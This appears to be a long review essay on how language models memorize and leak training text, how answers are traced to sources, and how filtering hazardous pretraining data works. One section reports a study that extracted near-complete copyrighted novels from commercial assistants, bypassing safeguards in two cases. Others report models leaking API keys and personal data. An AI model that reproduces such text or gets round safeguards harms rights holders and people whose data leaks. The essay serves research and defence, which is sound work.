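In a matched comparison, the tester sets the threshold by running the same test on control passages of the same kind and length that the model wasn't trained on. With 5,000 controls and an acceptable false-positive rate of 0.1%, the threshold is the fifth-highest control score. A training passage counts as memorized only if it scores higher.

The guarantee comes from ranking the passage's score among those of the 5,000 controls. If the passage were unseen text of the same kind, its score would be equally likely to take any of the 5,001 ranks, so its chance of landing in the top five would be 5 in 5,001, or about 0.1%. Guaranteeing a false-positive rate below 1 in 5,001 would require more than 5,000 controls.

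For the main experiment, Cooper and colleagues took 5,000 passages from Wikipedia entries dated between January 2021 and December 2023, when OLMo 2's training data ends. The controls were 5,000 passages from entries dated 2024. Each passage had a 50-token prefix and a suffix of either 10 or 50 tokens.

| OLMo 2 32B on Wikipedia | 10-token suffix | 50-token suffix |
|---|---|---|
| Training passages reproduced exactly, greedy decoding | 7.54% | 0.74% |
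| False-positive floor for the same test | 1.84% | 0.04% |
| Memorization rate from the probabilistic test, after subtracting a false-positive rate of about 0.1% | 1.06% | 2.64% |

With 10-token suffixes, the model reproduced 7.54% of the training passages, but it also reproduced 1.84% of unseen control passages. Predictability, rather than memorization, could therefore account for about a quarter of the apparent extraction. With 50-token suffixes, the model reproduced only one control passage, which contained older text that was probably in the training data.

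The probabilistic test puts the two lengths in the opposite order. Unseen 10-token suffixes are sometimes so predictable that a training suffix needed a probability above 0.95 to be distinguishable from them. For 50 tokens, a probability above 0.0000089 was enough, or about 79% per token on average. Long suffixes therefore give a lower raw score but much better evidence of memorization. The 2.64% is more than three times the rate found by greedy decoding at the same length, so greedy decoding, the standard test, missed most of the memorized passages.

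Liu and colleagues, and separately Morris and colleagues, argued in 2025 that extraction is unreliable evidence of memorization because models can complete text they weren't trained on. Cooper and colleagues reply that these studies counted some passages as unseen although near-duplicates were in the training data, and that a problem with one procedure doesn't discredit a calibrated one. The second point seems right, because the calibrated threshold already accounts for the model's ability to complete unseen text.

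The guarantee still depends on how well the controls match. An entry from 2022 covers events that other documents in the corpus also describe, while an entry from 2024 may cover events absent from the corpus. Some of the gap between them could therefore come from training on other text about the subject rather than from memorizing the sentence. This is less of a concern for a 50-token suffix, because the model has to reproduce the exact wording as well as the facts. The test also can't rule out memorization, since a passage that falls below the threshold may still be in the weights in a form that this prompt doesn't bring out.

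### Memorized but out of reach

Cooper and colleagues used a different comparison for books, because a single book isn't a sample from a population. They paired each of four books from Llama 3.1's training data with a book by the same author published after the model's training data ended. For example, they paired *The Hunger Games* with *Sunrise on the Reaping*, a 2025 novel from the same series. They slid a window along both books and set the threshold at the highest score of any passage in the newer book. Before doing this, they had to remove old quotations from the newer books. *Sunrise on the Reaping* repeatedly quotes Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven", which the model had very likely memorized, and leaving those quotations in would have raised the threshold far too high.

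For Llama 3.1 70B, the resulting thresholds were between 10^−27 and 10^−21. They are this small because each is a product of 50 token probabilities. A probability of 10^−27 works out to about 29% per token on average, and no 50-token passage of the new book's own prose scored higher than its threshold. By this standard, the model had memorized more than two thirds of *The Da Vinci Code* (68.5%), just over half of *The Hunger Games* (53.3%) and nearly a third of Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power* (31.3%). Most of this text was well above the threshold, since making the requirement 100,000 times stricter lowered the three figures only to 55.6%, 46.4% and 28.4%.

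By contrast, the test found effectively no memorization of the fourth book, Joseph Finder's thriller *Killer Instinct*. Only one passage exceeded its threshold, although the book was also in the training data.

Much of what the model had memorized would never appear in practice. The probability threshold for *The Da Vinci Code* was about 10^−21, and a passage with that probability would need around 3 × 10^21 tries for a 95% chance of appearing at least once. At a thousand tries per second, that would take nearly seven times the age of the universe. With 100,000 tries per passage, 12.3% of the novel would come out word for word, or 18.7% if near-verbatim copies count.

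Cooper and colleagues therefore reserve the term "extractable memorization" for passages that exceed the threshold set by unseen text and are practically certain to appear within a realistic number of tries. Their budget of 100,000 is only an illustration, and the right figure depends on who is prompting the model. Someone who has a model's weights can also search through its most probable continuations, as the *Gatsby* study did, and find some passages that random sampling would rarely produce. An audit that assumes a chat user's budget could thus underestimate the risk from a model whose weights are public.

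### Whole novels from production models

Unlike Llama 3.1, a base model with public weights, commercial assistants have been through post-training, and filters may check their output, so they might leak less. Ahmed and colleagues tested four of them between mid-August and mid-September 2025. They gave each model the opening of a book, tried to get it to write out the rest, and measured how much of the book appeared in long, nearly exact stretches. No matched control is needed at this length, since nobody could write a chapter of an existing novel by chance.

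For *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, the best runs recovered these shares of the book:

| Model | Share of the book recovered | Safeguards bypassed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | No |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | No |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | Yes |

GPT-4.1 refused to continue past the first chapter. Its 4.0% therefore partly reflects that refusal and is a poor measure of how much of the novel its weights contain. The table isn't a ranking of the four models, because the researchers used different settings for each one and don't claim to have extracted the most text possible from any of them.

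The Harry Potter result is also far from typical. Ahmed and colleagues tested eleven books still in copyright, and most of their experiments recovered 10% or less of the book. They had mostly picked books that Llama 3.1 70B was known to have memorized heavily, so a random selection would probably have yielded even less. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the main exception, reproducing nearly all of two books in copyright and two in the public domain.

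The researchers told the four companies about the problem in September 2025 and waited 90 days before publishing. The procedure still worked on some of the systems when that period ended. The experiment is now a year old, and its percentages are a poor guide to newer models. But it shows that post-training and filters can leave a great deal of memorized text in a model, and that in two of the four cases they didn't prevent its extraction.

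In GEMA v. OpenAI, a German music-rights society's case over song lyrics, a Munich court held that both the text in the model's weights and the text in its output infringed copyright, according to Mondaq's *AI Training Meets Copyright Law*. OpenAI has appealed, Deutschlandfunk's *Rechtsstreit* reported on 28 April 2026.

### Live credentials

One exact copy of a password or an API key, the string of characters that gives a program access to an online service, is enough to do harm. Leon (2025), in *Research finds 12,000 ‘Live’ API Keys and Passwords in DeepSeek's Training Data*, reported a scan that found working ones in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers train on. His employer, Truffle Security, specializes in finding exposed credentials. The Stack's *Teaching bad habits* gives the exact count as 11,908, and ITPro's *12,000 API keys and passwords were found*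 gives the size of the December 2024 archive as 2.67 billion pages. That is about one working credential for every 224,000 pages.

The headline about DeepSeek claims more than the scan shows. Truffle Security had no access to any company's private training data, and a developer may filter the archive before using it. The scan shows that credentials are available to train on, but not that any model learned them. A model is more likely to learn a credential that appears repeatedly. SC Magazine UK's *Common Crawl LLM Training Dataset Exposes Thousands of API Keys, Passwords* reports that 63% of the secrets appeared on more than one page, and The Stack mentions software firms that use the same key on several clients' sites.

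Some evidence now suggests that deployed models also output credentials. Zhao, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Practical Secrets Extraction against Black-box LLMs*, show six API keys that three models (Qwen3-27B, GPT-Codex 5.3 and Claude Haiku 4.5) returned and that matched public files on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The keys are long random strings, so each match is strong evidence that the model had stored the key, unless the system could look the file up.

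It is much weaker evidence about how often this happens. Zhao and colleagues don't report how many attempts it took to extract the six keys, and for ethical reasons they didn't check whether any of the keys still worked. Their larger experiments used keys they had planted in small models through further training. Those recovery rates can't be carried over to credentials that appeared once or twice among trillions of tokens of pretraining text.

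### Personal data

Email addresses are harder to interpret than keys, because a model can easily invent one that looks right. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) points out that a model asked to continue "please send an email to" nearly always writes something in the form of an address. The only way to know whether the address was leaked is to look it up in the training data. In one experiment, the researchers prompted GPT-J-6B, an older open model, 5,000 times with an empty email header. Its replies contained 374 different addresses from the Enron emails, a collection of company correspondence in its training data. The prompts contained no private information, so this kind of leak doesn't require the user to know part of the original document.

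Maricato measured the risk for individual documents. He took 500 documents from the Pile, a public training corpus, 300 with an email address and 200 with a telephone number. He gave the text just before each address or number to Pythia-6.9B, another older open model trained on the Pile, and sampled 32 continuations. He also tested each address or number with a prefix from a different document, to exclude strings that the model writes in any context. A document counted as leaking only if the model produced its exact address or number after its own prefix and not after the other document's.

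By that test, 83 of the 500 documents leaked, or 16.6%, with a margin of error from about 14% to 20%. The rate was 21.3% for email addresses and 9.5% for telephone numbers (19 of 200). The overall rate rose steadily with model size, from 5.6% for a model with 410 million weights to 16.6% for one with 6.9 billion. This agrees with the earlier finding by Carlini and colleagues that larger models leak more.

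The average combines very different rates. The largest model leaked 35.8% of the addresses and numbers in code, markup and configuration files, but 12.1% of those in prose. A likely reason is that programmers put the same contact line at the top of many files, so it appears many times in the training data. This repetition might also explain why training on a deduplicated corpus made no measurable difference. Deduplication usually removes copies of whole documents, so a contact line can survive in hundreds of files that otherwise differ.

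The control doesn't rule out the possibility that a model inferred the text from the prefix. If the prefix mentions Jane Smith of Tarnbeck, a model could work out "jane.smith@tarnbeck.com" without ever having seen it. It wouldn't do so after a prefix about somebody else, so the example would pass Maricato's test. Luo and colleagues mention earlier work arguing that cues like this inflate estimates of memorization. Comparable documents from outside the corpus, like those Cooper and colleagues use, would show how large the effect is. Telephone numbers are much harder to work out from a name, so the lower figure of 9.5% may be more trustworthy.

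Maricato also shows that an average over many documents can hide this kind of leak. He tested whether the same sampling could distinguish documents in the training data from similar ones outside it. Across a whole benchmark, adding the sampling results to a simple word-counting program that did not use the model brought no significant improvement. A privacy audit that reported only that result would have looked reassuring, although the model was reproducing dozens of people's addresses and numbers exactly.

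The way a model writes also affects leakage. Luo and colleagues studied diffusion language models, which start from a row of blanks and fill them in over several steps, rather than writing from left to right as conventional models do. In matched tests, the diffusion models leaked substantially less personal data. They leaked more when they filled in fewer blanks at each step, which is closer to how conventional models write. Nearly all of the best-known assistants still write from left to right, as far as their developers have said.

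### From famous novels to rare technical papers

None of these experiments measured how much weapons-relevant text a model reproduces. Cooper and colleagues tested Wikipedia and books, Ahmed and colleagues tested books, and Maricato and Zhao and colleagues looked for short identifying strings. There are several reasons to think that the figures for books are a poor guide to weapons-relevant text, and that a model able to recite a novel might not be able to recite a dangerous paper.

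Repetition is the most obvious factor. The text of a famous novel appears on the web in many copies, and reviews, fan sites and school essays quote it at length. A specialized technical paper may appear only once or a few times, perhaps with only its abstract outside a paywall. A model has far too little storage for its whole corpus, so it is usually unlikely to reproduce a passage that appears only once in its training data. The model trained on the complete text of both *Killer Instinct* and *The Da Vinci Code* but reproduced almost nothing of *Killer Instinct*, which is probably the better guide to how a model would handle a specialized paper.

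Length also matters, but in the opposite direction. Reciting a whole paper takes thousands of correct tokens, but a user may need only one value from it. Maricato found that Pythia-6.9B reproduced addresses and numbers from prose documents, but almost all the longer, arbitrary passages it recovered were code. A model could therefore fail a 50-token test on every page of a paper and still have stored a distinctive number from it. Technical papers are full of unusual names and figures, which are the hardest text to predict from general knowledge of English. A tester would have to score the critical name or figure separately, as Maricato did with telephone numbers.

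Good controls would also be hard to find. A novelist's next book is mostly new prose, but a research group's next paper often repeats its earlier descriptions of equipment and methods, sometimes word for word. Such a control would contain text the model had already seen, so the threshold would be too high and the tester would miss genuine memorization. Removing the repeated passages by hand, as Cooper and colleagues did with the Poe quotations, would require someone who knows the field well enough to recognize them.

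Finally, the standard test prompts the model with the 50 tokens that come before the passage being tested. Anyone who can supply those for a technical paper probably has the paper already and learns little from the model's copy. This is less true of an address that follows an empty email header, or of a novel that continues from its opening lines. Technical knowledge can also do harm without any copying, because a procedure works just as well in different words. If a textbook, a thesis and a forum post each describe the same step differently, a model has several chances to learn it without memorizing any of them.

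A developer worried about a particular document should therefore test that document rather than rely on an average from novels or Wikipedia. The developer should score its critical passages against unseen text of the same kind and estimate how many tries it would take to extract them. Even if no passage comes out word for word, the developer would still have to test separately for recall.

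## Tracing studies: where an answer comes from inside the model and the corpus

In tracing studies, researchers start from an answer that a model has given and look for its source in the corpus, the weights or the model's internal activity. Because they don't start from a training document, as extraction tests do, they can study answers that match no document, including false ones.

### How much of the wording is new

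The simplest form of tracing is a text search. Researchers cut the output into overlapping sequences of n tokens, known as n-grams, and work out what share of them never occurs in the corpus:

n-gram novelty = (n-grams in the output that the corpus lacks) / (all n-grams in the output)

Suppose the corpus contains only the sentence from the Tarnbeck P7 manual, "Before restarting the pump, set the relief valve to 6.2 bar." The model writes the same sentence with 4 instead of 6.2. If each word or number counts as one token, the output has ten 2-grams, and only "to 4" and "4 bar" are new, so the 2-gram novelty is 20%. Both of its 10-grams include the 4, so the 10-gram novelty is 100%.

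Neither figure indicates that the number is wrong. In a real web corpus, another pump's manual might contain the whole sentence with 4 bar, and the model's answer would then have no new wording but still be false for the P7. A correct answer worded differently from the corpus could consist almost entirely of new 10-grams.

Merrill, Elazar and Smith (2024), in *Evaluating n-Gram Novelty of Language Models Using Rusty-DAWG*, made this count for Pythia-12B against all 334 billion tokens of the Pile, its training corpus. The model generated 500 documents of 1,000 tokens each without a prompt. For comparison, they used Reddit posts and scientific papers that people wrote after the Pile was collected.

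| Share of sequences that are new | 2 tokens | 10 tokens | 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-12B | 8% | 93% | 99% |
| Later human text | 5% | 98% | 100% |

The model produced slightly more new word pairs than people did, but it repeated 10-token sequences more than three times as often (7% against 2%). Many of the repeated sequences were software licences and boilerplate code. One 64-token stretch of licence text occurs about 45,000 times in the Pile.

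The decoding settings mattered more than the difference between model and human text. When Merrill and colleagues lowered the temperature to 0.5, which concentrates sampling on the most probable tokens, the share of 10-grams that were novel fell from 93% to 71%. Larger models also repeated more. Pythia is an old model, so these percentages are mainly of historical interest, but they show that a single figure for a model's originality means little without the sequence length and decoding settings.

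*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025), a more recent tool, searches the training data of OLMo-2-32B-Instruct for text that also appears in the model's answer. The search covers 4.6 trillion tokens, including the post-training data, and takes about four and a half seconds. The index lists every position in the corpus in alphabetical order of the text that follows it, so the software can look up a phrase as a reader looks up a word in a dictionary. For each position in an answer, it finds the longest stretch starting there that occurs verbatim in the corpus, then drops any stretch that lies inside a longer one. It keeps the stretches with the rarest combinations of tokens, about 23 for an answer of 450 tokens, and retrieves up to ten documents for each.

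*OLMoTrace* suggests fact-checking as one use of its tool. When the model wrote that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World Fair, the tool found the same words in training documents, and a user could open the original web page to check whether it was reliable. But Liu and colleagues warn against treating a match as supporting evidence or as the cause of the answer. The retrieved documents are often only loosely related. On a scale from 0 to 3, a language model judge gave the top document an average relevance of 1.82.

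Matches can also stop in the middle of a claim. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, shows how the tool divides a short biography of the singer Celine Dion. One matched stretch ends with "when she won the 1988" and the next begins with "Eurovision Song Contest". The claim is true, but neither stretch contains all of it. A model could also join two accurate stretches into a false sentence, and both halves would still appear as matches.

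Changed wording can also hide copying. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on program code with renamed variables. Each new name broke the match into short fragments that appear in many files, so the true source of longer snippets no longer ranked first. A high novelty score therefore doesn't show that a model produced something independently.

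*HALoGEN* (2025) searched for the sources of false answers and found that they differed sharply by subject. Models often recommended software packages that don't exist, and in one case up to about 72% of the invented names appeared in pretraining data. Many of these names were real in another setting, such as a module inside one programmer's project or a discontinued package. Invented meetings between historical figures, however, seldom had any basis in the corpus. Llama models also gave people the wrong educational affiliations even though the correct ones often appeared in C4, a public web corpus. Only OLMo, among the models studied, has published training data, so the Llama search shows what was available on the web, not exactly what the model was trained on.

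### Which documents changed the answer

To find out whether a document actually affected an answer, a researcher could delete it, train the model again and compare. That would take a full training run for every document. An influence function estimates the result from the finished model instead:

influence of a document on an answer = −(∇f)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L

Here L is the model's prediction error on the document, and −∇L is the direction in which training on that document moves the weights. H describes how quickly the error on the whole corpus rises as the weights move in each direction, so H⁻¹ enlarges the movement in directions where that error rises slowly. The function f is the log-probability of the answer, and ∇f describes how it changes with each weight. A score of 1 means that the document makes the answer about 2.7 times as probable. For a model with billions of weights, H is far too large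 to compute, so researchers approximate it.

In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) applied this method to two models from Cohere, with 7 billion and 35 billion weights. Scoring an entire corpus for one question would take roughly as much computation as pretraining, so they used a sample of 5 million documents, or 2.5 billion tokens. Each model answered 40 factual questions, half of them correctly, and 40 simple mathematical ones, such as finding the slope of a line through two points. The researchers then ranked the 5 million documents by their influence on each answer.

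For the smaller model, the answer appeared in at least one of the 500 most influential documents for 55% of the factual questions, but only 7.4% of the mathematical ones. For the larger model, the figures were 30% and zero. Its factual percentage was probably lower because its factual questions were more obscure, such as the year Yale's Beinecke Library opened.

The mathematical answers drew mostly on documents that demonstrate a method. Pages showing how to calculate a slope, in equations or in code, ranked among the top 100 documents for 16 of the 20 slope questions in the smaller model and for all 20 in the larger one. A document that influenced one slope question also tended to influence others with different numbers. Factual questions mostly had no such overlap. It also largely disappeared for control questions that looked like the mathematical ones but required no reasoning, although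 Ruis and colleagues think shared formatting explains some of the overlap.

The main weakness is that the sample may have missed rare documents that contain the worked answers and that the models rely on. Ruis and colleagues consider this unlikely for arithmetic with small numbers, and they have some evidence. For 13 of 20 arithmetic questions, they found documents in the sample that gave the result of one of the steps, such as 7 − 4 = 3, but these documents weren't among the 500 most influential. They also tested the method on a smaller scale by deleting influential documents from a fine-tuning dataset and retraining. This reduced accuracy more than deleting random documents did. Still, the estimates ignore post-training and leave out attention layers, which move information between words.

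Later experiments support the explanation by changing the training data. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) trained a model with about a billion weights after replacing 0.09% of its data with synthetic mathematical problems. The model could solve problems that needed more steps than any it had trained on. In *Procedural Pretraining* (2026), models that first trained on abstract data governed by simple rules later did better on language, code and informal mathematics. Neither experiment repeats the comparison between factual and mathematical questions, so the percentages from the Cohere models still come from one study.

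If the explanation is right, it accounts for a common kind of error. A model that has learned the method from other manuals can write a sensible maintenance procedure for the P7, in new words and with the steps in the right order, but include a made-up valve setting.

### Removing recited text from the weights

Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, looked for the same division inside the weights. They measured curvature, which is how sharply the model's error rises when the weights shift in a given direction. A small shift in the wrong direction can stop the model from reciting a memorized passage. But different passages depend on different directions, so each of those directions shows almost no curvature when averaged over a large amount of text, while directions that many texts depend on still show high curvature.

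The researchers therefore removed the flattest directions from parts of three layers of OLMo-2 7B and retested the model.

| Task | Share of original performance that remained |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Open-book questions | 93–99% |
| Closed-book questions | 74–86% |
| Mathematics with much arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorized text | 3–16% |

After the edit, the model nearly stopped reciting memorized text but could still answer questions about a text in its prompt. Its ability to answer from memory declined more, mostly for rare facts. Accuracy hardly changed on countries' largest cities but fell by 78% on companies' chief executives. A developer who used this edit to prevent copying would also make the model less accurate on the kind of fact that models already get wrong most often.

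The edited model got worse at arithmetic, although Ruis and colleagues found that mathematical answers depend on general methods. One of its mistakes suggests how both results could be true, because the model kept the method and failed only at the calculation. Asked to add up the sheep in three cities, it wrote out the same steps as the original model and reached the same sum, 20 + 80 + 160, but gave the total as 220 instead of 260. This is a single example, and Merullo and colleagues can't say whether such sums are themselves memorized or depend on precise mechanisms that few other tasks use.

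The edit also made the model somewhat worse at predicting ordinary text, and memorized passages might return after further training. Curvature also does not reliably identify individual memorized items. *Loss Curvature as a Sampling-Free Proxy for Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2026) used a different kind of curvature on image generators and found that it could indicate when a model as a whole began to memorize, but not how many copies of a particular image were in the training data.

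### How a half-familiar name leads to an invented answer

The statistical bound from Kalai and colleagues explains why errors on rare facts are common, but not why an assistant declines to answer a question about one obscure person and makes something up about another. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) investigated this in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from their employer, Anthropic. They built a replacement model that approximates the original using 30 million "features", patterns of activity that often correspond to a recognizable concept. They then traced which features strengthened or weakened one another on a given prompt, and tested the results by changing the activity of those features in the original model.

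The first test used a name unfamiliar to the model. Given the opening "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" without the usual chat format, the model continued with "Pickleball". When the same thing was put as a chat question, it produced an apology and a statement that it had no record of him. Features related to sport still raised the probability of naming a sport, but a group of "can't answer" features outweighed them. These appeared to be active by default whenever the model was answering as an assistant, and features for unfamiliar names strengthened them further.

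When the model was asked about Michael Jordan, his name activated features for Jordan himself, which activated more general features for known people and known answers. Those suppressed the "can't answer" group, which is active by default, and the model replied "Basketball". When the researchers artificially activated the known-answer features in the question about Batkin, the model named a seemingly random sport, sometimes chess. When they suppressed the same features in the question about Jordan, it sometimes gave an uncertain reply such as "Hypothetical".

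A model can recognize a name without having learned the requested fact. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous AI paper that he didn't write. Several of the known-answer features were weakly active, apparently because the model recognized his name. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed these features strongly enough, the model declined to answer. It also declined, without any intervention, when they asked for a paper by Josh Batson, who is on their team and less famous than Karpathy.

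The same could happen with a pump. If Tarnbeck's name appeared in thousands of dealers' advertisements but the P7 manual appeared only once, the name might be familiar enough to switch off the default even though the model had never stored the pressure setting. The model would then generate a plausible number. It would be more likely to answer "I don't know" to a question about a manufacturer absent from its training text.

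Some interventions didn't work as expected. Activating the unknown-name features wasn't enough to make the model decline the Jordan question, and most effects required changes much larger than the features' normal activity. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that they found only part of the mechanism. Their method gave a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they published successful cases from one model. Automation has not yet solved this selection problem. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) used a language model to narrow 1,000 such traces to ten, and the researchers found two of those interesting.

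Some evidence suggests that the mechanism isn't unique to Claude. A forum post, *entity recognition feature steering in gemma 2 2b*, describes earlier work that found similar features in Google's small Gemma 2 2B model using English prompts, and extends it to other languages. In Arabic, Gemma confidently placed the Eiffel Tower in Dubai, and steering the features for known names still changed its answer. Gemma can therefore treat a name as familiar even when it has the facts wrong.

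### Wrong answers when the right one is available

The known-name account concerns whether the model answers at all. A separate problem is which answer it picks, and here it may go wrong even with useful information inside. Ruscio and Thompson (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, gave eight models of 1 to 8 billion weights 500 questions each about people, places and works. They used three decoding methods to check whether the first token of the correct answer was recoverable from the models' middle layers. In a substantial fraction of the failures it was, yet another token came out on top. What decides the outcome is the margin:

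margin = final score of the correct token − final score of its strongest rival

If the correct token scores 11.2 and its rival 11.9, the margin is −0.7. The rival is then about twice as probable, and greedy decoding always picks it. Common words can start with an advantage over rare ones. But removing the part of the signal linked to word frequency rarely produced the right answer, so frequency doesn't fully explain the errors.

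In most of the models, raising support for the correct token to the level typical of successful answers made it the top-ranked token in the majority of failures. But most of the full answers were still wrong. For example, "San" could begin either San Diego or San Jose. A recoverable first token is therefore weak evidence that the model "knew" the answer. Ruscio and Thompson also found that models sometimes failed a question in one format but answered it correctly in another, so a single wrong reply doesn't prove that a fact is missing from the weights. The current version of their paper corrects a processing error that had distorted several figures and one conclusion in an earlier version.

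Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, propose a related explanation, in which a frequent association overrides details in the prompt. For instance, a model asked about a lesser-known scientist might describe the achievements of a more famous one with a similar profile.

Some false answers may come from post-training. Developers often train models to reason at length before answering, and reward them only for the final answer. If a model writes that Mount Everest is in Arizona, corrects itself and finishes with the right answer, the reward makes the whole text more probable, including the false statement. *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training* (Atmakuru and Goyal, 2026) tested this on six open models. The researchers collected false statements from rewarded answers, turned them into multiple-choice questions and checked how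 often later versions of the model picked the falsehood. The rate rose by 4.83 percentage points on average, compared with 0.17 points for false statements from questions outside the training set. It rose almost as much for statements that the model had immediately retracted.

The increase per statement is modest, and picking a falsehood from a list doesn't mean that a model would generate it unprompted. But between 25% and 55% of the sentences in the models' reasoning contained a false statement, so training could reinforce many of them. The models also became less likely to abstain when asked about these points, by 7.23% on average. A search of the pretraining corpus would miss this source of error, and even OLMoTrace, which also covers post-training datasets, would probably find nothing, because the model generated the false statement itself during training.

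## Training experiments that remove hazardous documents

Tracing studies only estimate which documents shaped an answer, because retraining a model without each document in turn would cost too much. Researchers can test the effect of a whole subject directly by filtering out its documents and training a second model on the rest. If the two models match in every other way, any difference in how well they answer questions about the subject comes from the missing text.

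These experiments matter most for open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Users can remove such a model's refusals by training it further. Adding knowledge the model never acquired is harder, because the user has to find the text and train the model on it.

### Two models, one missing a subject

The fullest experiment of this kind is *Deep Ignorance*, by researchers at EleutherAI (a group that develops open models), the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford. They trained several models of identical design, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens. The first 500 billion tokens came from the web, and the rest were used in a final stage, called annealing, with more instructive and specialist text. One model was trained on the full corpus. For the others, the researchers removed text related to biological threats and used a little of the remaining text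 twice, so that every model trained on the same number of tokens.

The researchers' filter has a keyword stage and a classifier stage. In the keyword stage, a program searches every document for terms on a blocklist, which a language model compiled from 24,453 documents on potentially dangerous biology. Documents with fewer than two of these terms stay in the corpus, and the rest are flagged. This search takes little computation, and it cleared 91.58% of the pretraining documents. In the classifier stage, a small language model trained on 198,184 labelled examples is used to select which flagged documents to delete. Because it processes only flagged documents, it added less than 1% to the computation needed to train the main model.

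The strong filter removed every document flagged by the keyword search, without using the classifier. This removed 8.42% of the pretraining documents and 9.36% of the documents in the final stage. A weaker version used the classifier in the final stage and removed only 4.96% of the documents, so nearly half of the flagged documents were classified as harmless. The keyword search probably flagged many harmless web pages too. The experiment therefore shows the effect of removing most of the text related to a subject, which is a bigger change than removing a few dangerous papers.

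To measure the effect, the researchers used WMDP-Bio, a proxy benchmark of harmless questions on topics close to the hazardous ones. Models can often guess the answers to its four-option questions without knowing the subject (always picking the longest option scores 46%). The researchers therefore also put 1,076 of the questions in a fill-in format, where the model doesn't see the options. The tester calculates how probable the model finds each possible answer, corrects for length, and counts the most probable one as the model's choice. The filtered models scored about as well as random guessing on these questions.

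Filtering had a weaker effect on multiple-choice questions, even after the researchers dropped those that other models could guess from the options alone. It lowered the scores, but less than the best post-training safeguards did. It caused no apparent loss outside biology on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading comprehension.

This is good evidence that access to the documents causes the knowledge, at least in models of this size. But the unfiltered model wasn't an expert. The researchers trained it only until it reached 50% on the original four-option test, and they didn't test whether it could carry out a task or help a person attempting one.

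### How 2.9 points became 33%

Anthropic ran a similar experiment on text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of models from scratch, with one model in each pair trained on the full data and the other on filtered data. Filtering lowered accuracy on four-option questions about these weapons from 33.7% to 30.8%. The researchers report this drop of 2.9 percentage points as a 33% reduction because they measure accuracy relative to the 25% expected from guessing.

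The larger figure comes from subtracting the 25% that a model would score by guessing:

share of above-chance performance kept = (30.8 − 25) / (33.7 − 25) = 5.8 / 8.7 ≈ 0.67

The filtered model kept 67% of the unfiltered model's lead over random guessing. Suppose that a model reliably answers some questions and guesses at random on the rest. The unfiltered model's accuracy of 33.7% then means that it reliably answers 11.6% of the questions and gets a quarter of the others right by chance. The filtered model, at 30.8%, reliably answers 7.7%. Filtering removed a third of the reliable answers, but there were few to begin with. Dividing the 2.9-point drop by the full 33.7% gives a reduction of about 9%, which understates the loss because most of the 33.7% was due to chance.

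The 33% reduction is also imprecise, because each accuracy has a margin of 0.4 points. If that margin is one standard error and the two errors are independent, the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from about 22% to 44%. Chen and colleagues also chose their filter after seeing how several candidates did on these tests, which may slightly inflate the result.

Still, a model that keeps two thirds of its above-chance performance scores well above the near-chance results in *Deep Ignorance*. Part of the difference may come from the question format, since the Anthropic test let the model compare the options. The filters also had different aims. The keyword filter deliberately removed too much, while Anthropic chose a threshold at which no score on a test of harmless ability fell significantly.

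Anthropic's experiment also shows how hard it is to judge a filter without training a model. Chen and colleagues first tested their classifiers on artificial documents, made by having a language model answer harmful and harmless questions. The best classifier on this test was a large model with written instructions about what to flag. It was too expensive to run on the whole corpus, so they tried it as a second step after a cheaper classifier. The combination slightly raised the score on weapons questions instead of lowering it. They suspect that real web pages differ too much from the artificial documents. A developer might discover such a failure only after a long and expensive training run.

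### Deleting words instead of pages

Both filters delete whole documents. Suppose one line of a long page about garden ponds gives the relief valve setting of the Tarnbeck P7, the fictional pump from earlier. A document filter must either remove the whole page or leave the setting in, while a token filter can remove just that line and keep the rest.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, compared filtering whole documents with filtering individual tokens, using models of 61 million to 1.8 billion weights. Models this small have too little knowledge of weapons to test, so medicine stood in for the hazardous subject and biology for the neighbouring subject to preserve. One kind of token filtering left medical words in the context but didn't train the model to predict them, and the other replaced them with a placeholder. Across filters that removed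 from 3% to 50% of all tokens, token filtering consistently did less damage to biology than document filtering for the same loss of medical ability.

They express the effect on medicine as a slowdown in compute, the amount of calculation that goes into training:

slowdown = compute used to train the filtered model / compute an unfiltered model needs to predict medical text equally well

For the largest model, which had 1.8 billion weights, replacing tokens gave a slowdown of over 7,000, compared with about 30 for document filtering. The token-filtered model predicted medical text no better than an unfiltered model trained with less than 1/7,000 of the compute. The slowdown does not measure how much work it would take to restore the knowledge, and later tests of restoration gave far smaller ratios.

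The exact ratio of 7,000 is also somewhat uncertain, because it seems to depend on extending the trend line below the smallest model that Rathi and Radford trained. In their kind of training, compute grows roughly with the square of a model's size, so their smallest model took about 1/870 of the compute of their largest. The ranking of the two methods doesn't depend on this extrapolation, and both became more effective as the models grew.

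On two sets of medical exam questions, the filtered models scored near chance. Token filtering slightly lowered scores in biology and had no effect on subjects less related to medicine. But filtering alone did not teach the models to abstain when researchers asked them everyday health questions. One wrote that "Bone cysts are a type of bacteria", and another that dry lips could be a symptom of cancer or heart disease. A wrong answer to a weapons-related question may be safer than a right one, but a wrong answer is clearly not safer for a patient.

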